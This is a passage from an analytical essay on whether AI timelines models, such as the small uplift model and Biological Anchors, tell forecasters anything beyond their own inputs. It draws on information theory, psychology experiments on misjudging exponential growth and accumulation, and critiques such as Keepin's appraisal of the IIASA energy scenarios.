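|---|---|---|
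| 4 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| 6 months | 25 months | 34 months |

If all four combinations of doubling time and milestone are equally likely, a forecaster who sees neither input should give a 25% chance that the automated coder arrives within 20 months, for an average penalty of 0.81 bits. A forecaster who can use only the doubling time will say 0% if it is six months and 50% if it is four, for an average penalty of 0.5 bits. The doubling time therefore gives that forecaster 0.31 bits of usable information, and the milestone alone would give the same amount. The model's output gives the answer, which makes all 0.81 bits usable. But usable information depends on the observer as well as the data, and the model adds nothing for most people, who can combine two inputs this simple without help.

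Processing data can help someone with limited data, as it can someone with limited computing power, even when it adds no information. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) studies a program that sorts items into two classes after seeing a few labelled examples of each. With ten examples per class, 1,000 measurements per example, and fairly distinct classes (a separation of 4 on the paper's scale), its formula gives an error rate of about 30%. First reducing the measurements to 100 combinations that preserve the difference between the classes lowers the error rate to about 10%, because there is less noise that could be mistaken for a pattern. An ideal classifier would be wrong about 2% of the time with or without this step. However, learning which combinations to keep takes many unlabelled examples, so in practice part of the gain comes from extra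 data.

### Structure that computation brings out

V-information concerns a single question W, whereas Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much a limited observer can learn from data in general. One of their puzzles is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess without seeing any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short, and together they determined everything that followed. Yet the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, almost none of which is new according to the standard theories.

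Finzi and colleagues consider programs that assign probabilities to the data and have to run within a time limit. They choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average penalty for its predictions. They call the first term *epiplexity*, which measures the structure this observer can find in the data. The second is *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random. The string 01010101… has little of either. A series of coin flips has a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can give every flip a 50% chance.

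A deterministic procedure can increase both. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell apart from coin flips. If the seed has 256 bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, however long the output is. But an observer with limited computing power who doesn't know the seed has to treat a million bits of output as roughly a million coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption, though nobody has proved it.

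This kind of new information is useless to a forecaster because it only makes the data harder to predict. The experiments with cellular automata are more encouraging. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that update together by a fixed rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates under three different rules.

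- **Rule 15:** each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 updates the reversals cancel out and the row has simply moved along. The models learned this quickly, and there was little else to learn.
- **Rule 30:** each cell copies its left neighbour, but takes the opposite value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. The models made no progress.
- **Rule 54:** each cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1. The models kept improving throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high.

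An ideal observer could work out the final row from the first under any of these rules, so it would learn nothing from seeing the final row. For the language models, one rule produced almost nothing to learn, another produced pure noise, and a third produced a rich set of patterns, though all three were equally simple. So computation can create learnable structure, but it doesn't always.

A second experiment compared models that directly predicted the final row of rule 54 with models that worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the step-by-step models did worse, probably because they could not complete the steps. The direct models seem to have used shortcuts, such as recognising shapes that travel along the row and learning what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and had a much shorter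 description. A forecaster who relies on rules of thumb about growth is a little like the direct models, and one who runs a timelines model is like the step-by-step models.

*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) argues that someone who sees only the output of a market-crisis simulator can learn from it, but that the output's epiplexity may collapse if the learner also has the simulator's code. Code helps only an observer who has time to run it, so having the formula for the small model did not necessarily mean that Kokotajlo had nothing to learn from its output. A forecaster who knows a large model's equations but has no computer is in the same position as the step-by-step models that could not finish.

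Finzi and colleagues also criticise V-information for ignoring how much computing it takes to find a good rule. In the RSA example, "raise to the seventh power and take the remainder" is quick to apply, so a V that contains every quick rule contains this one, even if nobody knows that the exponent is seven. Their own estimates count the computing needed to train a model as well as to use it.

For forecasting, though, epiplexity has a drawback that V-information lacks, because it measures structure whether or not it is relevant. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the moves written either before or after the final position. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised their epiplexity. Models trained on the position-first games later did much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. A timelines model could likewise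 produce intricate results that are irrelevant to when the automated coder arrives.

### What no calculation can supply

If X carries no information about W, then neither does f(X), for any function and any observer. Levin puts it this way in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026, first published in 1984): "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" For ideal observers, the claim follows from the data processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues prove that V-information is also zero when two quantities are independent.

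In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some cells of a random 32-cell row and trained models to predict the row after four updates of rule 30. With enough computing power, the penalty fell to one bit per hidden cell and stayed there, because the models had worked out everything that followed from the visible cells and the remaining information was missing from their data.

So if Kokotajlo's three guesses had no connection with real progress in AI, nobody could learn anything about the automated coder from the date May 2028. These theorems can't show whether forecasters' inputs are ever that bad. But W can also be the date that the guesses imply. X always contains full information about that date, and the calculation makes the information usable, so the weak conclusion holds even when the inputs are worthless.

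V-information also assumes that observers use what they see as well as their rules allow, which people may not do. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and is right only half the time. A forecaster who ignores it and says 50% has a log loss of one bit. A forecaster who assigns 90% to the model's answer has an average log loss of 1.74 bits, so seeing the output has made their forecasts worse.

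These results all concern algorithms, and they apply to human forecasters only by analogy. For a computer program, a researcher can specify V exactly and measure the average penalty over thousands of cases. Nobody can list the prediction rules available to a person, and those rules can change, since someone who can't combine three inputs in their head may manage it with a pencil. The automated coder will also arrive at most once, so there aren't thousands of cases to average over.

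## How well people work out the consequences of their own beliefs

Psychologists can test people's reasoning by giving them problems with known answers. Many of these problems involve the same kinds of calculation as an AI timelines model, such as working out where repeated doubling leads or how long two uncertain stages will take together. The experiments therefore test the argument's second premise, that forecasters cannot work out unaided what their beliefs jointly imply. "Unaided" can mean without a computer or without any arithmetic at all, and experiments differ in which they test.

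### Exponential growth

Suppose an index stands at 3 in 1971 and rises to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years. If the trend continues, it will reach 22,026 in 1980. Timmers and Wagenaar chose this example for *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* because they expected readers to find the answer hard to believe.

They also summarise an influential 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria, in which people continued series like this one by intuition. When the true series grew by a factor of e^b each year, people answered as if it grew by a factor of αe^(βb), where α is usually close to 1 and β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example, b is 1, so the index grows by a factor of 2.72 a year. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would use a factor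 of 1.22 and predict about 400 for 1980.

These exact values may not be reliable. Hamann (2022) calls the increasingly cited 1975 study "seriously flawed" in *On getting it right by being wrong*. But later experiments with other methods also found that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each judged 20 graphs of an epidemic. They greatly underestimated its growth on an ordinary scale but came close to the right answer on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line.

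Timmers and Wagenaar found that people also predict growth better from an inverted series, such as the falling number of square miles per person in a growing population instead of the rising number of people per square mile. They gave 35 students 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each, and told them not to use formal mathematics. Among those who predicted the value for 1980, the typical β rose to between 0.5 and 0.7, and the best quarter were about right. An ideal reasoner would do equally well with either version, because each can be calculated from the other.

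Other students in the experiment estimated when a falling series would reach a given level, and they did better still. The right answer was always 1980, and even relatively weak students typically said 1980 or 1982. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters, who also estimate when something will happen, because a large error in the level of a fast-growing quantity can mean only a small error in the date.

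Kokotajlo also had an advantage over these students, because he started with a doubling time and didn't have to judge the growth rate from a series. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) thought that people go wrong mainly in judging the growth rate, and apply the rate they have in mind fairly consistently (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*). If so, a forecaster who already has a doubling time should avoid the main source of error.

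An experiment from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that people don't always work out the consequences of what they know. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told Americans how many infections there were and that the number was doubling every three days. One group estimated the number 15 days later in a single step. Another group first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, although both groups had the same information.

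Five doublings multiply a number by 32. The small uplift model needs 4.25 doublings, so the two problems are similarly hard. If a forecaster underestimated the growth of uplift minus one by the same factor of 2.73, their estimate would be about one and a half doublings too low. Each doubling takes five months, so they would predict the automated coder about seven months too late, a third of the 21-month wait.

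The experiment shows that working in steps changes what people conclude from the same two numbers. The higher estimates were not necessarily better predictions, because a participant could reasonably have expected the doubling to slow as people began to stay at home.

People can also contradict themselves when estimating growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which participants estimated how many cases a disease would cause if it spread quickly, how many if it spread slowly, and how many the slower spread would prevent. The last number should equal the difference between the first two. Among participants who estimated the prevented cases first, only 14% gave exactly the difference when the spread was described by its growth rate, and 66% gave a smaller number. When it was described by its doubling time, 5% gave exactly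 the difference and 76% gave a smaller number. Doubling times made estimates less biased overall, but not more consistent. This is unusually direct evidence that people fail to work out the consequences of their own beliefs, because it compares their answers with what their other answers imply.

People also don't seem to know when they need help. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, paid participants for accurate estimates and found that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy. Participants could also pay for help with the arithmetic, but how much they were willing to pay had little to do with how much the help would improve their answers. A forecaster who feels sure they would learn nothing new from a model could therefore easily be wrong.

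### Quantities that build up

A *stock* is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a bathtub. Its *flows* are the rates at which it fills and drains. The stock rises whenever the inflow is larger than the outflow, even if the inflow is falling.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, tested this with a graph of how many people enter and leave a department store in each of 30 minutes. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave than enter after that. A reader can see without calculating that the store is fullest at minute 13, where the two lines cross, and emptiest at the end, because the later net loss is twice the earlier net gain.

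The participants were 173 students on a graduate course at MIT. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Almost all could read the graph, with 96% identifying when the most people entered and 95% when the most people left. But only 44% knew when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake, made by 29%, was to say the store was fullest at minute 8, when it was filling fastest. Another 17% said the graph did not contain the answer.

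Cronin and colleagues then tried to make the problem easier. They used 12 minutes of data instead of 30, and replaced the graph with a bar chart, a table or plain text. They also changed the story to water in a bathtub or the distance between two cars. None of these changes made a clear difference to how well people did.

In another version, 32 business undergraduates had up to an hour and could leave as soon as all their answers were right. On the first try, 16% knew when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest. The experimenter told them which answers were wrong and let them try again. The students needed 4.6 attempts on average to get both right, and some never did. They had pencil, paper and plenty of time, so a lack of opportunity to work out the answer doesn't explain their mistakes.

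Cronin and colleagues think many people assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. This assumption is correct if the net flow grows exponentially, because the stock then does too, but it is wrong when growth isn't exponential.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland explains that his group's large timelines model includes a research stock, which accumulates from research effort and determines how efficient AI software becomes. He also expects investment and hiring to grow more slowly within a few years if AI has not automated much research by then. The shortcut would start to mislead people at that point, because they would expect the research stock to level off when research effort does, but the stock keeps rising as long as researchers keep adding to it.

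### Why medians cannot be added

Forecasters often summarise their uncertainty with a median, a date they think is as likely to be too early as too late. Adding the medians of successive stages can give a badly wrong median for the whole.

Suppose a project has two stages, and each independently has an equal chance of taking 1, 2 or 12 years. The median total is 13 years, though someone who added the 2-year medians of the two stages might expect 4. The nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24 years.

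| | Second stage takes 1 year | 2 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage takes 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| **2 years** | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| **12 years** | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In order, the nine totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24 years, so the median is 13. The project has a four in nine chance of finishing within 4 years, since that happens only if neither stage takes 12. Averages, unlike medians, can always be added, so if each stage takes 5 years on average, the whole project takes 10 on average.

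Lifland gives a real example in the interview. His median date was then about 2032 for the automated coder and about 2035 for an AI that beats the top human experts at almost every cognitive task. He has since changed both dates. His median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years, rather than the three years a listener would naturally infer from those dates. Lifland explained that the wait for the first milestone and the wait from the first to the second both have long tails, meaning that each could be very long. When two such waits are added together, the median of the total is well above the sum of their medians, as in the table.

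The answer also depends on how the stages are related. If the two stages in the example always took the same length of time, the only possible totals would be 2, 4 and 24 years, and the median would be 4 after all. Lifland thinks his two waits are correlated. If an automated coder arrives soon, AI progress probably takes less computing power and research than he feared, so the next milestone should come sooner. The median for each stage is therefore not enough to determine the median of the total. To run a simulation, forecasters have to state the whole distribution for each stage and how the stages are related, which they may never have thought about.

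People also have trouble with uncertainties that multiply. In *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016), participants considered an investment that starts at 10,000 and either gains 70% or loses 60% in each of 12 periods, with equal chance. They chose one of five ranges for the final value and won €20 if a simulated run ended in their range. The most popular choice, at 43%, was 12,800 to 19,200. Only 6% chose the lowest range, up to 6,400, which had an 80% chance of winning.

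One gain and one loss together multiply the value by 1.7 × 0.4 = 0.68. After six of each, the investment is worth 10,000 × 0.68⁶, or 989, which is the median. The average is almost 18,000, because a few lucky runs end with very high values. The popular range contains the average, but only about 12% of runs end in that range. The participants' choices would win them about €2 on average, when they could have won €16.

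In related experiments with large gains and losses, about 90% of participants overestimated the median. They also generally underestimated how wide the range of likely outcomes was. Timelines models often multiply uncertain inputs too, so forecasters who combine these inputs by intuition may well give ranges of dates that are too narrow.

### Judging several events together

The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether forecasters follow this rule. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's typical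 estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the more specific story seem more likely.

*AI 2027* faced a similar difficulty. Lifland says in the interview that the team wanted to include as much detail as they could while keeping the story plausible, although each added detail made the whole less likely. But choosing the most likely event at every point would also have misled readers. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. A five-year scenario that always chose the most likely event would therefore contain nothing extraordinary, although the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or 84%.

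AI researchers as a group have also given forecasts that don't fit together. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when such machines could be built for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116.

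The wording of the questions also mattered. Some researchers gave the year by which a milestone had, for example, a 50% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. Both answers describe the same distribution, but the second group's tended to imply later dates.

Forecasts have changed so much since 2023 that the dates are now mainly of historical interest. As in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, different people answered the different questions, so the inconsistency is between groups, and no individual had to contradict themselves. But the researchers were assigned to the questions at random, so differences of opinion between the groups are very unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. Those who forecast the automation of all occupations had first considered several particular jobs, which may have made them think of more obstacles.

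### Does the calculation make forecasts more accurate?

A person's beliefs can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening and a 90% chance of not happening has made no logical mistake, even if the event happens. Working out what one's beliefs imply removes one source of error, but it could make a forecast worse if those beliefs are less reliable than the direct judgement they replace.

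Experiments on *decomposition* test this. Instead of directly guessing how many cups of coffee a country drinks in a year, for example, a person can multiply guesses for the population, the share who drink coffee and the number of cups each drinker has in a year. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies. Decomposition had helped with nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not with six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Decomposition again improved estimates of extreme, uncertain quantities, but it often made other estimates worse.

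Breaking an estimate into parts, known as decomposition, can make it less accurate because errors in the parts can multiply. If three guesses are each 30% too high, their product is about 2.2 times the true value, and a person with a fair idea of the total would have done better to guess it directly. In a 2001 review of the research, MacGregor advised forecasters to use decomposition only when they can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole. He also warned that multiplying is especially risky when the errors are likely to go in the same direction.

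It isn't clear which side of this line AI timelines fall on. The arrival date of the automated coder is uncertain, so a direct judgement of it is probably poor. But the parts are uncertain too, since the evidence on present uplift ranged from 1.04x to 4x. These experiments also used quantities that the researchers could look up, which isn't yet possible for the arrival date of a new technology.

Researchers have also tried adjusting people's forecasts to make them consistent. If someone gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, the closest consistent pair is 60% and 40%. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked forecasters for several related probabilities, adjusted each person's answers to be consistent, and gave more weight to people whose original answers were closer to consistent.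 Their combined forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.

Some of that gain may have little to do with logic, since the people the weighting favours for their consistency may also know more about the subject or take more care. Something similar may be true of AI forecasters. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked language models sets of logically related questions about the future. Models with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate, but this correlation doesn't show that making a model's answers consistent would make them more accurate.

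The evidence that people learn something new from calculation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves their forecasts. The argument's weak conclusion depends only on the first claim.

### Which models people need

How well the second premise holds depends on the model. Ciccione and colleagues found that people can extend a straight line by eye almost as well as a model can, so the output of a model that does only this will rarely surprise anyone.

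A model with constant doubling is an intermediate case. Intuition often underestimates the growth, but anyone who counts the doublings one by one can get the right answer in a minute. For the small uplift model, then, the premise holds only for forecasters who guess rather than calculate. Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Professional forecasters may well be more likely to do the calculation, though Kokotajlo, who is one, did not do it in his head.

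Forecasters can seldom work out by hand what several uncertain inputs imply together. Three inputs with ten possible values each give 1,000 combinations, and the forecaster must also consider how the inputs are related. The premise that people miss consequences of their own beliefs is strongest for models that also include stocks (quantities that accumulate) and feedback, since many people with good mathematical training can't work out how even a single stock changes without feedback, even when they have time to think.

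A computer can't correct every mistake, however. Cordes and colleagues say that a calculator can fix errors of arithmetic but not conceptual errors. If a modeller wrongly believes that a stock follows its inflow and writes that belief into the equations, the program will work out the consequences without any errors of arithmetic.

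## The garbage-in, garbage-out objection in its different forms

Someone who dismisses a forecast as "garbage in, garbage out" may mean one of several things. They may think that one of the inputs is wrong, or that many small errors add up. They may reject the equations, or suspect that somebody entered the answer at the start and the calculation is only for show. Pointing out that people cannot see everything their beliefs imply is a good reply to some of these complaints but irrelevant to others.

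### An input is wrong

A model's output contains no information about the world that its inputs lack (the data processing inequality), so no calculation can repair a bad input. One badly wrong number can therefore spoil a forecast even when everything else is right.

This happened to Biological Anchors, the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person. She then estimated the growth of developers' *effective compute*, which is the computation they can use for training, adjusted for the efficiency of their algorithms. Her median date for AGI was about 2050.

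Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of Cotra's estimates have held up well. She was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient each year. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

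The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the forecast date. Alexander estimates that AI had to cover a gap of roughly a factor of a trillion. By a rough calculation, that takes about 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years if it is 10.7-fold. (Cotra's own calculation was more complicated and gave a later date.) By contrast, a tenfold error in the amount of computation AGI needs would change the date by less than two years, even at the slower rate. Many critics attacked the biological comparisons, some of which were very strange, but Alexander finds that dropping all except the most plausible one barely changes the result.

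Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and found that the amount had halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards AGI because researchers could not optimise for it directly, so she settled on an efficiency gain of 30% a year, which halves the computation needed about every 32 months. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even the unadjusted rate from the study, 68% a year, would have been far too low. Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

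The usual reply to this objection is that anyone can replace a wrong input and rerun the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a more detailed model based on Cotra's, in which AI also speeds up AI research. With its original inputs, it predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy by about 2040, though Alexander gives the date as 2043. In 2025 John Crox changed two of the inputs.

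| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth of effective compute, using Epoch AI's data | late 2034 |
| Share of AI research tasks that AI could automate in 2024, set to 2.5% | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox averaged over more and less aggressive scenarios and arrived at 2030. The date moved by a decade without much change to the equations.

This is a good reply, but only one of Crox's changes was a measurement. The 2.5% figure was a judgement that Crox admitted was hard to ground in data, and it lowered the effective compute needed for full automation about 5,000-fold. The new date agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but that is weak support because they have been watching the same growth in computing. The correction also came five years after Cotra's report, too late for anyone who had already made plans around 2050.

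Forecasters who doubt an input can enter a range of values before they learn the right one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Biological Anchors for using single values for important quantities such as algorithmic progress. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. If she had used a range for algorithmic progress that reflected how little she had studied it, the model would have given early dates a higher probability. She already knew that this input was her weakest, so she could have calculated how much that weakness affected her forecast.

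But people's limited reasoning does not justify the wrong number. Cotra could learn something by working out that her inputs implied a date of about 2050, even though one of those inputs was badly wrong.

### Errors accumulate

Small errors in several inputs can make a model less accurate than a guess, which is why MacGregor advised people to break up an estimate only when they can judge the parts better than the whole. For a model that multiplies its inputs, we can calculate exactly how much better the estimates of the parts have to be.

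Measure each error in doublings, so that an estimate of twice the true value is off by +1 and an estimate of half the true value is off by −1. These are errors in the base-2 logarithm, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The error in the output is therefore the sum of the errors in the inputs:

e = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

Suppose each error is zero on average, and let σᵢ be the standard deviation, or typical size, of the error in input i. The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation. The variance of the sum is

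V_model = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) + 2 × (the covariances of all pairs of errors).

The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so it is positive if the errors tend to go in the same direction. The model alone beats a direct judgement only if V_model is smaller than V_guess, the variance of the error in the direct judgement.

For example, three inputs might each be off by a typical factor of 2 (one doubling), while a direct judgement might be off by a typical factor of 5 (2.32 doublings).

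| Estimate | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Model, independent errors | 3 | factor of 3.3 |
| Model, errors correlated at 0.5 | 6 | factor of 5.5 |
| Direct judgement | 5.4 | factor of 5 |

The model is more accurate if the errors in its inputs are independent and less accurate if their correlation is above about 0.4. Correlations that high are plausible when one person supplies all the inputs, because someone who is too optimistic about AI will probably be too optimistic about every input. Alexander notes that in Biological Anchors the smaller errors "unfortunately all shared the same direction" as the large one.

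Forecasters can also combine the two estimates. If they give the logarithm of the model's output a weight of w and the logarithm of the guess a weight of 1 − w, the most accurate choice is

w = (V_guess − C) / (V_model + V_guess − 2C),

where C is the covariance between the model's error and the guess's error. Suppose C is zero. When the errors in the inputs are independent, the model should get 64% of the weight, and the combination is off by a typical factor of 2.6. If the model gives 20 months and the guess is 80, the combined estimate is 33 months. When the errors in the inputs are correlated at 0.5, the model should still get 47%, and the combination is off by a factor of 3.2. So a model that is worse than a guess can still improve it. The gain is smaller if the model and the guess tend to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are also correlated at 0.5, the combination is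 off by a factor of 4.2.

The formula also shows when the limits of people's reasoning are enough to answer this objection. Suppose a forecaster's guess rests on exactly the same beliefs as the model's inputs, and differs from the model's output only because the forecaster cannot do the calculation in their head. The guess then contains all of the model's error plus a separate error of reasoning, so C equals V_model and w equals 1. The forecaster should drop the guess and use the output, however bad the inputs are, because the guess is based on the same beliefs.

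But a guess can be more accurate than the model if it draws on knowledge the model leaves out, such as how long similar technologies took to arrive. Nobody knows these variances for AI timelines, so the formula is more useful for seeing what the answer depends on than for calculating a weight.

Input errors accumulate more in some models than in others. In the uplift formula, the number of doublings is a logarithm, which shrinks errors. Suppose the doubling time, the present value of uplift minus one, and its value at the milestone are each off by an independent factor of 2. The wait is then off by a factor of roughly 2.2, mostly because of the error in the doubling time, compared with 3.3 if the model simply multiplied the three inputs.

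An error in present uplift can still distort the forecast, because a modest error in uplift can be a huge error in uplift minus one. Lowering uplift from 2x to 1.04x cuts it by slightly less than half but divides uplift minus one by 25, so the wait grows from 21 months to about 44. METR's higher figure of 1.2x gives 33 months, and the 4x from Anthropic's survey gives 13. Kokotajlo's evidence about this one input was therefore consistent with dates more than two and a half years apart, which is hard to see from the figures 1.04 and 4 alone.

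### The forecaster never accepted the equations

A forecaster may agree with every input to a model and still reject its structure. The output then does not follow from the forecaster's own beliefs. This objection denies the argument's fourth premise. It does not depend on the limits of human reasoning, since even a logically omniscient forecaster who rejected the structure could not derive the output from their own beliefs.

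Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made this kind of objection to Biological Anchors. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky expected a change in how people build AI that would be more than another gain in efficiency and would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which people could not build in 1900 but could in 1920.

So far the structure has done better than this objection suggests. In 2026, Alexander found only two breaks in the trends. The computation used for training started growing faster around 2010, which Cotra had taken into account, and time horizons started growing faster around 2024, when developers let models compute for longer before answering. He did not think either was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky could not have learned this by running Cotra's model, because the evidence came from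 later events.

Most people are less certain than this about a model's structure. Let S be the claim that the structure is right and C an outcome, such as an automated coder by 2030. Then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S).

If the model gives C a probability of 80%, and the forecaster thinks the model's structure has a 30% chance of being right, the case where it is right contributes 24 percentage points to their overall probability of C. The case where it is wrong can contribute anything from 0 to 70 points, depending on how likely they think C would be then. Their overall probability could therefore be anywhere between 24% and 94%, and the model does little to narrow it down.

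A forecaster can learn more from a model they consider incomplete than from one they consider wrong. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones before then. On this view, the model describes only one of two routes to AGI. If it gives existing methods a 50% chance of success by 2050, and new methods have an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. Someone who accepts the model for one route can therefore treat its probability as a minimum. Alexander thinks this reasoning correctly pointed to dates before 2050, although existing methods turned out to be the faster route.

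Modellers can also turn a disputed equation into an input. The AI Futures Project's large model lets users choose whether time horizons grow exponentially, faster than that or more slowly. Michelle Ma, who writes about AI governance, doubted the faster-than-exponential growth in the older *AI 2027* timelines model and set its probability to about zero in the code.

This works only for disagreements that the modeller expected or that a user can find in the code. Another critic later found several other problems with the same model that Ma had missed. Somebody who thinks AI progress depends on something the model leaves out will find no setting for it.

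### The output restates an input

The most damaging complaint is that the model adds nothing to its assumptions. The blogger Nostalgebraist said this about Biological Anchors, calling it a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually have enough for AGI, however much it takes. Alexander replies that the model needs this assumption but also calculates when AGI will arrive, which can't be worked out from the assumption alone. However, he credits Nostalgebraist with noticing that such a complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, and that the figure for algorithmic progress was poorly supported.

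The complaint is stronger when the output is almost identical to something the modeller typed in. The best-documented case comes from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. Its 1981 study, *Energy in a Finite World*, presented two detailed scenarios for world energy up to 2030. The study took seven years and about $6.5 million, and more than 140 scientists worked on it. Its computer models covered energy demand, energy supply and economic effects in seven world regions. The supply model calculated the cheapest way to meet demand within limits such as how much coal a region could mine each year.

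Bill Keepin came to the institute to study these models and ended up writing a critique, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983). He took the demand for electricity and liquid fuel as given and tried to reproduce the supply scenarios with a hand calculator, working in most detail on a region made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan and Australia.

- **Oil:** the inputs divided the region's oil into three price classes and set yearly limits on extraction and imports. Keepin assumed that the region would import as much as it could and extract the cheapest oil at the maximum rate. When that ran out, in the early 2020s, it would move to the next class.
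- **Coal and gas:** he simply drew the yearly limits on a graph.
- **Electricity:** he ranked the technologies by cost and used each one up to its limit until supply met demand.

Keepin's results for oil, coal and gas were almost the same as the published ones, and his results for electricity in the high-growth scenario were identical up to 2010. *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984), a journal article published the following year, concluded that several of the main results came from "input data that pass through the models unchanged". Brian Wynne reached a similar conclusion in the same journal.

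Keepin also found that small differences in the inputs could produce very different results. The scenarios gave a large role to the fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. In the main region he examined, electricity from conventional reactors cost $136 per kilowatt-year until 2005, when the cheap uranium ran out and the cost rose to $146. Electricity from breeders cost $143. This cost advantage of about 2%, decades in the future, was enough to make the model build breeders as fast as the limits allowed. In the low-growth scenario for Latin America, 1.6% of the uranium was classed as cheap. Keepin calculated that raising this to 8.7% would have eliminated breeders there before 2030.

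A model that always chooses the cheapest option can both copy its inputs and react strongly to small changes in them. It uses the cheapest option up to the limit set in the inputs, and it switches as soon as another option becomes slightly cheaper.

Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner agreed that such models behave this way. In their reply, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (Häfele and Rogner, 1984), they argued that the solutions look trivial only after someone has found them: "There is nothing easier than a solved problem." They also said that experts had worked hard to set the limits, and that the models were meant to keep thousands of numbers consistent, not to predict the future.

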